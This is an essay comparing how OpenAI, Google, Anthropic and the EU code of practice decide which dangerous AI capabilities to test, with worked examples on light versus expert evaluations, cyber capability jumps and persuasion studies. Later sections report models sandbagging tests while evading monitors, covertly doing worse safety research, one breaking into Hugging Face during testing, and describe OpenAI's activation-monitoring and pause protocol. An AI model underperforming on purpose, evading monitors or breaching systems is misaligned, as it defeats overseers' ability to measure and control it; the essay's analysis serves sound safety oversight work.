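When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, it listed other measures in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*: its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi argues that the need for a wider response from society "does not get OpenAI off the hook". Monitoring does have clear limits, since it detects a campaign only after it has started and can't cover a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers.

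OpenAI's main reason for giving nuclear weapons tests lower priority is that classified knowledge keeps outsiders from studying the risk fully. It adds that an attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. It puts biological tests first because biological threats could do more harm. But classification makes nuclear testing difficult, not impossible. The EU code lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" as an example of a suitable method, and a government laboratory could test with the classified material itself.

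Anthropic has one threshold for AI that can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams. It gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples of fields where this could threaten international security. For now, it focuses its evaluations on AI research because, it says, this field probably suits the current strengths of AI systems and is easier to assess. It also argues that automated AI research could speed up progress so much that the other threats would develop very quickly.

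These explanations mix three different reasons for testing a domain less:

| Decision | The model is far from the threshold | The ability is hard to measure | Something else handles it better |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on manipulation | Not given as a reason | Yes, methods are at an early stage | Yes, mainly monitoring |
| OpenAI on nuclear weapons | Not directly; the physical barriers lie outside the model | Yes, the knowledge is classified | Partly, through controls on materials and information |
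| Anthropic on energy, robotics and weapons research | Partly, since AI research suits models better | Yes, compared with AI research | Not given as a reason |

Only the first column is an argument from thresholds. OpenAI's criteria for tracking a domain, by contrast, don't consider how close the current model is to causing the harm. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible.

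All three reasons can lower the value of a test in the formula. If a domain is remote, *q* is small because the model has probably not crossed the threshold. If the ability is hard to measure, *q* is small because the test would probably miss a crossing. Good protection from another source makes *B* smaller because a wrong decision would do less harm.

Different reasons for not testing a domain call for different responses. A developer that skips a domain because its models are far from the danger threshold should check again as they improve. If there is no good test, the developer should help create one, and until then it can't claim to know that its models are far from the threshold. If it relies on monitoring instead, it should give the public some evidence that the monitoring works. When a developer describes all three reasons as "focusing on the most serious risks", outsiders can't easily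 tell which response is needed.

### How a developer can know that a domain is remote

The obvious objection to concentrating expert effort near thresholds is that a developer must already know which thresholds its model is near. A developer that has never tested its model for help with chemical weapons seems to have no basis for saying that the model is far from the danger threshold in that domain.

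Supporters reply that general ability scores are useful evidence alongside direct tests, because a model that is poor at science and problem-solving is unlikely to be excellent at one difficult application of them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends general benchmarks partly for this reason, and says developers typically exempt models well below the frontier from further assessment of dangerous abilities. For stronger models, it bases the depth of testing largely on distance from the threshold. A small rise in score could matter near the threshold, but a model far below it may not need a detailed study after a modest improvement over its predecessor, because it wouldn't be close even if the measurement were far off.

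Earlier models provide a second kind of evidence. If a developer has found one model safe without special safeguards, and a new one scores consistently lower on relevant tests, the new model is probably safe too. Under the EU code, developers also gather information that doesn't depend on their own model, through literature reviews, interviews with experts and studies of what competitors' models can do. If specialists still find the best available models useless for some step in making a weapon, a weaker model probably won't help with it either.

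METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template by a research organisation that tests AI models, combines several of these. It lets developers well behind the frontier treat a model as not posing catastrophic risk if three conditions are met. The model must score below set levels on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. It must also score well below human experts and leading models from early 2024 on cheap tests related to each listed danger. The developer must not have specially trained it on chemical or biological data. If any condition is not met, the developer has to begin more intensive evaluations.

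One of the suggested tests for biology is BioLP-Bench. METR lists an average expert score of 38.4% on it, compared with 33% for OpenAI's o1 and 20% for the older GPT-4o. METR leaves each developer to set the cut-off, but a model scoring 5% would be far below all three scores.

This reply works well for a developer that is behind others. It is weaker for the company with the most capable model, because no stronger model has been tested for comparison and the model may have abilities that outside researchers haven't yet seen. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that models with similar general scores can differ in narrow, dangerous areas. A model that gains a new kind of ability, such as helping with laboratory work through images or video, may need a thorough assessment even if its general scores are below the frontier.

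The condition about chemical and biological data deals with one such case, and the light tests for each danger are meant to catch others. METR's evidence that a domain is far from a danger threshold therefore includes a light test in that domain. A developer that follows the template can save its specialists for the domains that need them, but it still has to run at least a light test in every domain.

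## The mixed view: light tests everywhere, expert tests on a trigger

An automated test that costs a few thousand dollars can be worth running even where the danger looks remote, but an expert test there usually isn't. Under the mixed view, developers would therefore run light tests in every domain on every model and bring in experts only after a trigger, which is a result or event specified in advance that obliges them to investigate further. A trigger could be a score above a set level or a serious incident involving a similar model.

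The saving can be large. Suppose developers release 100 models and check each in four domains, and the model is above the danger threshold in 40 of the 400 checks. As in the earlier example, an expert test catches 80% of dangerous models. All these figures are invented.

| Policy | Expert tests needed | Dangerous cases found, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert test every time | 400 | 32 |
| Light test first; it catches 90% and gives false alarms on 20% | 108 | 29 |
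| Light test with a lower alarm level; it catches 98% and gives false alarms on 40% | 183 | 31 |
| Poor light test; it catches 50% and gives false alarms on 20% | 92 | 16 |

With a good light test, developers need about a quarter as many expert tests and find nearly as many dangerous cases. With a poor one, they find half as many and save hardly any more expert time. The table assumes that the two tests miss models for unrelated reasons. If they tend to miss the same models, putting a light test first causes fewer additional misses. How well a mixed policy works therefore depends on how good the light test is, where the developer sets the trigger, and whether anyone has to act on it.

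The EU, Google and OpenAI combine light and expert tests in different ways. Under the EU code, developers test thoroughly before release and more lightly at other times. Google assesses a new model in full and then checks later versions for changes. OpenAI begins with automated tests and adds expert ones if it thinks it needs them.

### The EU code's lighter tests

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, describe a continuous assessment in Measure 1.2 of the safety chapter. It runs during development and after release, and has four parts:

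1. The developer chooses its "trigger points" and justifies them in its safety framework. In the code, these are occasions for a light test, not results that call for an expert one. A trigger point could be a date, an amount of training computation or a stage of development. It could also be a change in who can use the model, which tools it has, or how much computing it uses to answer.
2. At each trigger point, the developer runs lighter tests, such as automated ones. These need not meet the quality rules in Appendix 3.
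3. The developer also monitors the model after release and takes account of serious incidents.
4. Depending on what it learns, the developer makes its assessment broader or deeper, or carries out a full one.

A mixed policy needs a firm rule at the fourth step, but the code sets no score at which a developer must call in experts. "Increasing the breadth and/or depth" of an assessment could mean one more question set or a month's work by virologists. Measure 1.2 also doesn't require each round of light tests to cover every risk.

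The rules for a full assessment are firmer. Before putting a model on the market, a developer must complete an assessment that includes the four mandatory risks. It must do another if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Such grounds include further training, new tools, a near miss involving a similar model, and better test methods that cast doubt on earlier results. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

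Developers must also list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their safety case would no longer hold. If one of these occurs, it is a ground for a new assessment. This is the closest the code comes to a trigger for expert tests, but developers write the list themselves, so its usefulness depends on how specific they are. "The model solves more than half of our hard cyber exercises" would be a usable trigger, while "The model's capabilities increase significantly" would leave open when to test.

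The light tests in Measure 1.2 therefore cover the periods between full assessments. They don't replace expert tests at release in domains far from a danger threshold, as they would under a purely mixed policy. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission begins enforcing the underlying legal duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect.

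### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

Under Appendix 2 of the code, a developer may skip certain duties, including some expert testing, if its model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The developer compares the models separately for each risk, so a model can qualify in one domain but not another.

To serve as a reference, a model must meet three conditions. First, it must either have had a full assessment that found its risks acceptable and was reported to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. Second, the developer must know enough about the model, which the code presumes for the developer's own models. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

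An older model can therefore be a reference even if it never had a full assessment. But a new model can use such a reference only if it scores no higher than a model from before July 2025, which is unlikely for a leading developer's new flagship.

The new model then has to pass three comparisons with the reference:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
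- The new model scores no higher on any relevant light benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor gain in ability if it doesn't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, for instance in the model's design, tools or safeguards, that could be expected to make it materially more dangerous.

The benchmarks must be at least state of the art, and the developer must run them under Measure 3.2, which applies the quality rules in Appendix 3. The lighter tests at trigger points don't have to meet those rules, so a quick overnight run doesn't automatically count as evidence for the exemption, even though both kinds of test are "light".

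### A worked example

Suppose a developer released a model in January after a full assessment that found all its risks acceptable. In June it finishes an updated model that has had extra training in programming. The developer runs light benchmarks on both, with these invented results:

| Light benchmark | January model | June model |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: laboratory troubleshooting | 58% | 57% |
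| Biology: virology questions | 64% | 64% |
| Chemistry questions | 49% | 48% |
| Cyber: simple exercises | 71% | 83% |
| Cyber: hard exercises | 22% | 41% |

The chemistry scores matter because the code treats all CBRN dangers as a single risk, so good biology results alone would not be enough. We assume that the June model also does no better on radiological and nuclear tests.

The June model meets the benchmark condition for CBRN, but the developer still has to consider the other two. A model that is better at programming might be able to run specialist biology software that the January model couldn't, and virology questions might not reveal this new route to harm. If the developer finds no such problem, it may treat the June model as similarly safe for CBRN.

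In cyber, the June model scores 12 points higher on the simple exercises and 19 points higher on the hard ones. The developer can't dismiss that as a minor gain, so the exemption doesn't apply. Its duties for the June model are now as follows:

| Duty | CBRN | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Run light benchmarks under Measure 3.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Analyse the risk and decide whether it is acceptable | Yes, though earlier work may still apply | Yes |
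| Have independent outsiders test the model before release | No | Yes, unless an early search finds nobody qualified |
| Give independent outsiders free access after release | No | Yes |
| Justify use of the exemption in the report to the AI Office | Yes | Not applicable |
| Update that report at least every six months, if this is one of the developer's most capable models | Yes | Yes |

The exemption mainly saves the developer from finding outside microbiologists and chemists. It does not release the developer from doing its own tests.

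The six-month update still applies because the developer can skip it on grounds of similarity only if the June model is similarly safe for every identified risk, and it isn't for cyber. The code is less clear about the public summary of the report, which a developer need not publish for "a similarly safe or safer model". Since a model has that status only for a particular risk, the safest reading is that this developer must still publish the summary.

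The developer also has to decide whether equal scores reflect equal ability. On a set of 400 questions, a score of 64% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. The June model could therefore be a few points better at virology than the January model and still get the same score by chance. Quadrupling the number of questions would halve the standard error. The code calls for a sufficiently wide safety margin for this kind of uncertainty but gives no figure.

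### When the reference model loses its status

Suppose that in September, outside researchers find prompts that get far more help with pathogens from the January model than the developer's tests did. The developer now has reason to think the model's CBRN risk is unacceptable, so it can no longer use the January model as a safe reference for that risk.

Under Appendix 2, the developer has six months, in this case until March, either to find another safe reference model that the June model resembles or to treat the June model as an ordinary one and do everything it had skipped, including bringing in outside evaluators for CBRN. Appendix 2 doesn't require the developer to take the June model off the market in the meantime.

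Six months is a long time if the same prompts work on the June model, which they may well do. Other parts of the code should make the developer act sooner. Samwald and colleagues count a reference model and the models compared with it as "similar models", and a near miss involving one is a ground for updating the June model's report within a reasonable time. If the developer concludes that the June model's risk is no longer acceptable, it must take appropriate measures, such as restricting or withdrawing the model, before going further.

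Small gains could also add up without any single reference model losing its status. Appendix 2 doesn't stop a similarly safe model from becoming the reference for the next one once it has its own completed assessment. If each of eight updates scored 1.5 points higher than the last, a developer might dismiss every gain as minor, but the eighth would score 12 points above the original, the same gap that ruled out the exemption on the simple cyber exercises. Comparing every update with the original model as well as the latest one would prevent this.

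### Google's early alarm

After fully assessing a new frontier model, Google checks later versions for material change at the end of each post-training run, which is further training after a model's main training. Staff compare the new version's origin, size, types of input and output, and general benchmark scores with those of the last version they fully assessed.

When a model improves enough, Google has to decide whether the new version needs another full assessment. To help decide, it may run light versions of its danger tests, including automated benchmarks, to confirm the model is still below the relevant thresholds.

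The EU exemption requires benchmarks in the domain concerned, whereas Google's framework lets the company use a model's general ability to decide whether to look further. A later version that had improved at one dangerous task, but not much in general, might therefore never get a light test for that task. Google's policy is not quite one of light tests everywhere, at least for later versions.

Google's full assessments centre on "early warning evaluations", which estimate how close a model is to a danger threshold. For its main thresholds, Google sets an "alert threshold" at a lower level. The alert is meant to go off if the model might reach the main threshold before the next full assessment. Google publishes no formula, but the reasoning is roughly:

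alert level = danger threshold − (expected monthly progress × months until the next assessment)

Suppose the danger threshold corresponds to a score of 80, scores are rising by 4 points a month, and the next assessment is six months away. The alert level should then be 56. If progress doubles to 8 points a month, the developer must lower the alert level to 32 or repeat the assessment every three months. Google says it may run these tests more often or adjust the alert thresholds if progress makes its safety buffer inadequate.

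Google may base an alert on expert opinion as well as test scores. For the danger that AI will speed up AI research, it may also use evidence of how much its own research has accelerated. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into using AI this way than Google does, so its own experience is a reasonable guide.

Once a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the main danger threshold, consulting internal and external experts "as needed", and makes a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards, but it may instead include updating the alert threshold if Google judges that the model is still far from the main threshold and its risks are acceptable.

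Changing the alarm level will sometimes be right, for example if an easy question set triggered the alarm too soon. But it also lets Google move an alarm that its own model has just set off. Outsiders would find this easier to trust if Google published the old level, the new one and its reasons for the change. The version discussed here is 3.1, the latest of four listed on Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*. The earliest dates from May 2024.

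### OpenAI's deep dives

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to the mixed view, because OpenAI runs automated "Scalable Evaluations" on every model the framework covers before release. Each evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance to signal that the model may have crossed a danger threshold. To make the tests sensitive, OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the most capable settings and the best available supporting software.

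The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide that the model has crossed a danger threshold and recommend safeguards. If no score reached its indicative threshold, the group may decide that the model hasn't crossed a danger threshold. Or it can ask for a deep dive, which might involve expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or tests by another organisation.

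The indicative threshold does not oblige anyone to call in experts. The framework describes a deep dive as appropriate if the group "needs additional evidence", and OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations. This flexibility lets the group go straight to safeguards, which leaves the experts free for other work. But it also lets the group decide that a worrying score came from a flawed test and take no further action.

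The automated tests also don't cover every danger OpenAI has named. They apply to the three domains with thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, which leaves out nuclear weapons. In its second framework, OpenAI also promises automated tests before release, but for manipulation it relies mainly on monitoring afterward.

According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI uses this arrangement because it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needs tests that can keep up. It continues the deep dives partly "to ensure the scalable evaluations are measuring the right things".

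That second purpose calls for some expert tests that no alarm has prompted, because experts who examine only models that set off an alarm will find the false alarms but never the misses. In the example at the start of this section, the good light test clears 292 cases, 4 of them dangerous, while the poor one clears 308, 20 of them dangerous. If experts tested 30 cleared cases chosen at random, they would have roughly an 80% chance of finding at least one missed danger with the poor test and about a 30% chance with the good one. OpenAI's framework mentions periodic deep dives to validate its automated tests, but doesn't specify a schedule or how many should examine models with clear results.

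In 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model. It was the first system card under the current framework. The Safety Advisory Group found that neither model reached High in any of the three domains.

That verdict doesn't show whether any of the domains was far from the threshold. OpenAI had just dropped the ratings "low" and "medium", saying that they played no operational part in its work. A model just short of High now gets the same verdict as one nowhere near it, so readers have to look at the individual scores to tell the difference.

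Astra, by contrast, set off an alarm. OpenAI gathered more evidence and ran further tests before it put the model at Critical, but it required monitoring without waiting for the results. The requirement began on 7 August 2026, the day OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability, and applied whenever Astra was running with access to tools.

### A firmer trigger

OpenAI's monitoring follows a much stricter version of the mixed approach. The background is that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

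OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it thought most dangerous, mainly the internal use of its frontier models and their reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The gap in monitoring shows a risk in any policy that turns a light check on or off according to a developer's estimate of risk. A developer that underestimates the risk will turn off the check that might have corrected its estimate.

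OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the replacement. A fast detector examines the model's internal activity as it generates each token, a small piece of text. The detector passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

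This monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and tests involving tools, for every model at least as capable as one called Sol. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models.

Monitoring is meant to catch bad behaviour as it happens, while a capability test measures what a model could do. But a rule similar to the one for monitoring alarms could apply to capability tests. At present, OpenAI's committee decides whether a high score on a capability test deserves a closer look. Under the new rule, a high score would hold up the release until experts had shown that it was a false alarm. OpenAI could adopt this rule in its planned revision of the Preparedness Framework, which it says will bring together its safeguards across training and release.

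### Expert time, waivers and expiry dates

Supporters of the mixed view can disagree about whether the minimum should include any expert time. The EU code requires some at release, when even a developer that qualifies to skip outside evaluators must ensure its own testers have relevant knowledge and adequate time. OpenAI's minimum consists of automated tests, and Google leaves the use of experts largely to its own judgement.

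As a compromise, a developer could pick a few cleared domains at random and give each one two days of a specialist's time. This would take less specialist time than testing every domain that way, and it would give some idea of how often the light tests fail. If an outsider made the selection, the developer would also have a reason to run every light test well, since any of them might be checked.

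There is also the question of who may waive a test. All three systems leave the first decision to the developer:

| What the developer may skip | Who decides | What ends the waiver |
|---|---|---|
| EU code: outside evaluators for a similarly safe model | The developer, with written reasons to the AI Office | The reference model loses its status; the developer then has six months |
| Google: a full assessment before a low-risk release, such as to a few trusted testers | The appropriate governance body at Google | No date given |
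| Google: a full assessment of a later version | Google | A material gain that could undermine the safety case |
| OpenAI: extra safety measures for a model derived from one below High | OpenAI | Reason to believe that ability has increased significantly |

Only the EU code obliges the developer to send its reasons to an outside body, the AI Office. The office doesn't have to approve them in advance, but it can object.

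Google's rule for trusted testers requires the governance body to find the remaining risk acceptable even if the model has already reached a danger threshold. This is safer than a waiver that depends on the danger being remote, because it still holds if the company has misjudged the model's ability. But it suits a release to a few people the company knows, and would rarely work for a public release.

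OpenAI's rule covers models it has made from an earlier one by fine-tuning, compression, or distillation (training a new model on the outputs of another). If the earlier model was below High, the new one ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its ability has risen significantly. If nobody has run even a light test on the new model, such a rise may go unnoticed.

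A waiver that ends only when someone discovers a problem also needs a light test or monitoring. An expiry date would be simpler. A developer that waived expert tests for chemical weapons in January might have to renew the waiver by July, with new light tests and written reasons, even if nothing seemed to have changed.

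## Whether a skipped domain can cross its threshold unseen

Suppose a developer decides that a domain is remote and stops testing it. At each release there is a 3% chance that the new model is the first to cross the danger threshold, and every later model stays above it. These figures are invented. The chance that no model crosses in six releases is 0.97 multiplied by itself six times, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of a crossing that nobody has seen:

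1 − 0.97^6 ≈ 0.167

Suppose the developer runs a light test on every model, and the test catches 60% of crossings. How much the test helps depends on why it misses the other 40%.

If the misses are a matter of luck, the next test may catch what the last one missed. The test has only one chance to catch a crossing at the sixth release, and fails 40% of the time. It has two chances at a crossing at the fifth release, and fails both times with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Adding up all six possibilities gives the chance that a crossing is still hidden at the end:

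0.03 × (0.97^5 × 0.4 + 0.97^4 × 0.4^2 + … + 0.4^6) ≈ 0.017

That is just under 2%. But a test may miss the same kind of crossing every time. For example, biology questions that leave out laboratory technique will miss a model whose strength is laboratory technique, however often the developer runs them. In that case, 40% of crossings are never detected, and the chance of an unseen crossing is 0.4 × 0.167, or about 7%.

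| Policy | Chance of a crossing still unseen after six releases | If a model crosses, average number of releases above the threshold without anyone knowing |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 17% | 3.6 |
| Light test, misses due to luck | 2% | 0.6 |
| Light test, same misses every time | 7% | 1.4 |

The 2% figure makes the test look slightly better than it is. Even when misses are due to luck, there is a 7% chance that at least one dangerous model is released unnoticed, because the test misses the danger 40% of the time on its first attempt. The developer usually finds out at the next release, which is useful if the model runs on the developer's own computers and can still have safeguards added, but much less useful if people have already downloaded the weights.

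Real tests probably miss for both reasons, but a developer that reuses the same questions and elicitation should expect a figure closer to 7%. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in tests, would also move the figure toward 7%. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can do this without the company's monitors noticing, at least when testers push it to evade them. In November 2026, OpenAI also reported that staff had noticed a model covertly doing worse work on safety research, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it.

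The 3% matters as much as the 60%. At 0.1% per release, skipping six releases carries a risk of only 0.6%. It is also a strong assumption that the risk is constant. If abilities rise smoothly, a model far below the threshold has almost no chance of crossing it at the next release, and the developer can safely wait to test the domain. Skipping a domain far from its threshold is dangerous only if ability in it can jump or if the developer has misjudged the distance.

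### How far cyber ability moved in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and described its hacking skills as a leap. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked this by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

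Mythos Preview clearly improved sharply at exploiting flaws, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack. Epoch could not tell how much better it was at finding them. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The maintainers of curl, a code library that several AI tools had reportedly already scanned, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. A developer that tested only for finding flaws might have seen little change in the domain, even though the model's ability to exploit them had improved sharply.

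A developer can also miss a crossing without skipping any domain, if it tests an early version of a model and releases a later one. Some outsiders had results from an early version of Mythos Preview that was about level with GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi argues that Claude Mythos is roughly what one would expect given its larger size and the time that had passed, though the renewed ability to build larger models is a kind of break in the trend. If that is right, a developer has some warning of a jump, because it knows a model's size before training it. It would then be reasonable to end every waiver when a much larger model comes along, whatever the last scores were.

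Epoch's estimate also gives a rough idea of how long a developer can go without testing a domain. If a domain is 24 months from its threshold on the current trend, a jump like Mythos Preview's would reduce that to 17 months, and one at the top of Epoch's range would reduce it to 11. The developer could skip tests for most of a year, but not for two years. This is a weak basis for a rule, since it comes from one model in one domain, and another domain could jump further. The developer would also need a test score and a trend to estimate the 24 months.

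OpenAI's ratings also changed quickly. The *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, rated that model Low in cybersecurity, the lowest of four levels. GPT-4.5 solved 2% of the professional-level exercises when given twelve attempts at each. A year later, according to its September statement, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High. Astra reached Critical seven months after that.

The comparison exaggerates the speed of progress somewhat, because GPT-4.5 was not OpenAI's best model for programming at the time and the company has since changed its definitions. The Critical threshold used to require a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", but now it only requires doing so in many well-defended critical systems. Even so, a developer that saw the 2% result in February 2025 and stopped testing cybersecurity for eighteen months would have missed the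 crossing of two thresholds.

No leading developer set cyber testing aside. OpenAI ran cyber tests throughout, and so did outsiders. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, says the institute has tracked AI hacking since 2023 with progressively harder tests. It calls Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

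This attention proved useful with Astra, which was still in development on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical ability. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and later delayed parts of the model's development and release. Light and expert tests both contributed to the final rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 more recent flaws. Astra also did well on that set, using two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led sessions, it then broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

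The cyber results are good evidence that capability in a domain can increase a lot within a few releases. But cyber was tested throughout that period, so the results don't show what developers would miss by skipping a domain.

### Persuasion, which OpenAI stopped testing

Persuasion is closer to a real case of skipping. OpenAI removed it from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, preferring to handle it with usage rules and monitoring after release. OpenAI also left persuasion off the list of research categories, which thezvi called the one big change that was definitely not acceptable.

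Persuasion already looked fairly close to its threshold at the time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated a model Medium if it was about as persuasive as a typical opinion article or a conversation with an ordinary person. High meant as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and Critical meant able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), recent models had already risen to Medium. The 2023 rules allowed OpenAI to release only models rated Medium or below after safeguards, so a rise of one more level, to High, would have blocked a release unless safeguards brought the rating back down.

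OpenAI ran light tests of GPT-4.5's persuasion, in which it tried to manipulate another AI, GPT-4o. In MakeMePay, GPT-4.5 played a con artist and got GPT-4o to pay it in 57% of conversations. In MakeMeSay, it had to get GPT-4o to say a secret word without arousing suspicion, and succeeded 72% of the time. OpenAI was already reconsidering this approach. It noted in the system card that real persuasion also depends on how somebody personalises and distributes the content, and on how people encounter it over time.

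Two large studies have since tested AI persuasion on people. Hackenburg (Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute), Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

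| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. A further eight hours of coaching, using the AI that had beaten them, did not significantly improve their performance. When the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

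Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

These results show what happens once someone is in a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied how often such conversations arise when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search and other familiar features, and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these had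 a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The secret arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point in a vote (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the secret arguments had a small but statistically significant effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

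Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Even then, 40% never encountered it. But those who saw the arguments were not much more persuaded, perhaps because a passing remark is far less persuasive than a long discussion. Users also became a little more likely to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it.

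The experiment covered one issue that few people feel strongly about, and the participants knew they were in a study. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, but a company could train a model to be more persuasive, or push harder and accept a greater risk of detection. Velez and colleagues add that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

Running OpenAI's light tests routinely probably wouldn't have changed anything the company did. A model's score for tricking GPT-4o doesn't show how the model compares with a skilled human, and nobody had worked out which score would correspond to High.

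An expert trial like the one Hackenburg and colleagues ran might have changed the risk rating. In that trial, the AI moved opinions nearly three times as far as ordinary people did, and a conversation with an ordinary person was one of the old benchmarks for Medium. It's hard to say whether that makes the AI as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", because the 2023 framework doesn't define how persuasive such a person is. But the old rules would have required OpenAI to decide, and a High rating would have blocked the release until safeguards reduced the risk.

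The field experiment suggests that such a block would have been largely unwarranted if the worry was a chatbot slipping politics into everyday conversations. It is less reassuring about a campaign or a fraudster who uses a model to contact people directly, because then every conversation is meant to persuade, though few people may stay for 14 minutes without being paid to. In the earlier formula, the first study raises the probability that a test would change a decision (*q*), while the second lowers the loss that the change would avoid (*B*). Velez and colleagues conclude that future evaluations should measure how often persuasive content reaches users as well as how well it works. A test before release can't measure that reach, which partly supports OpenAI's preference for monitoring.

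A developer's own test is also a poor defence if the developer is doing the persuading. Outsiders could detect this by asking a chatbot the same questions at intervals and checking whether its answers become more political.

OpenAI stopped testing the domain, but it did not really go unseen, because a government institute helped to run a much more demanding test than either of OpenAI's games. The experiments took seven months and involved 295 human persuaders, and the results came out in June 2026, fourteen months after OpenAI's decision. No developer could repeat that for every model, but a trial of this size fits the Frontier Model Forum's suggestion of occasional large trials on representative models.

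The gap in testing may be why we don't know exactly when AI became more persuasive than people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which AI was no more persuasive than people on average, and later studies suggesting that some chatbots could match or beat ordinary people. By late 2025, AI was beating champion debaters. Outside researchers therefore recorded roughly how the change happened, but their studies used different models and methods, so it is hard to tell which release made the difference. This makes the next step harder to forecast, but it falls well short of showing that OpenAI released a dangerous model because it had stopped testing for persuasion.

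### Whether general ability predicts the rest

A developer that skips a domain can still watch the model's general scores, which would be enough if ability in every domain rose and fell with general ability. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, instead called for action when risk increased in any single category, on the grounds that abilities in different domains do not necessarily improve at the same rate.

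A comparison of seven models by the US standards agency NIST shows that some general tests predict hacking scores much better than others. The table shows how four of the tests in the comparison correlate with Cybench, a set of hacking exercises on which the models scored between 16.7% and 73.5%. The correlations are calculated from NIST's scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that a test predicts Cybench scores perfectly, and 0 that it doesn't help predict them.

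| Test | Lowest and highest score | Correlation with Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 85.5% to 90.2% | 0.27 |
| GPQA, advanced science | 71.2% to 86.9% | 0.56 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 25.4% to 66.7% | 0.74 |
| CVE-Bench, another hacking test | 26.7% to 66.7% | 0.80 |

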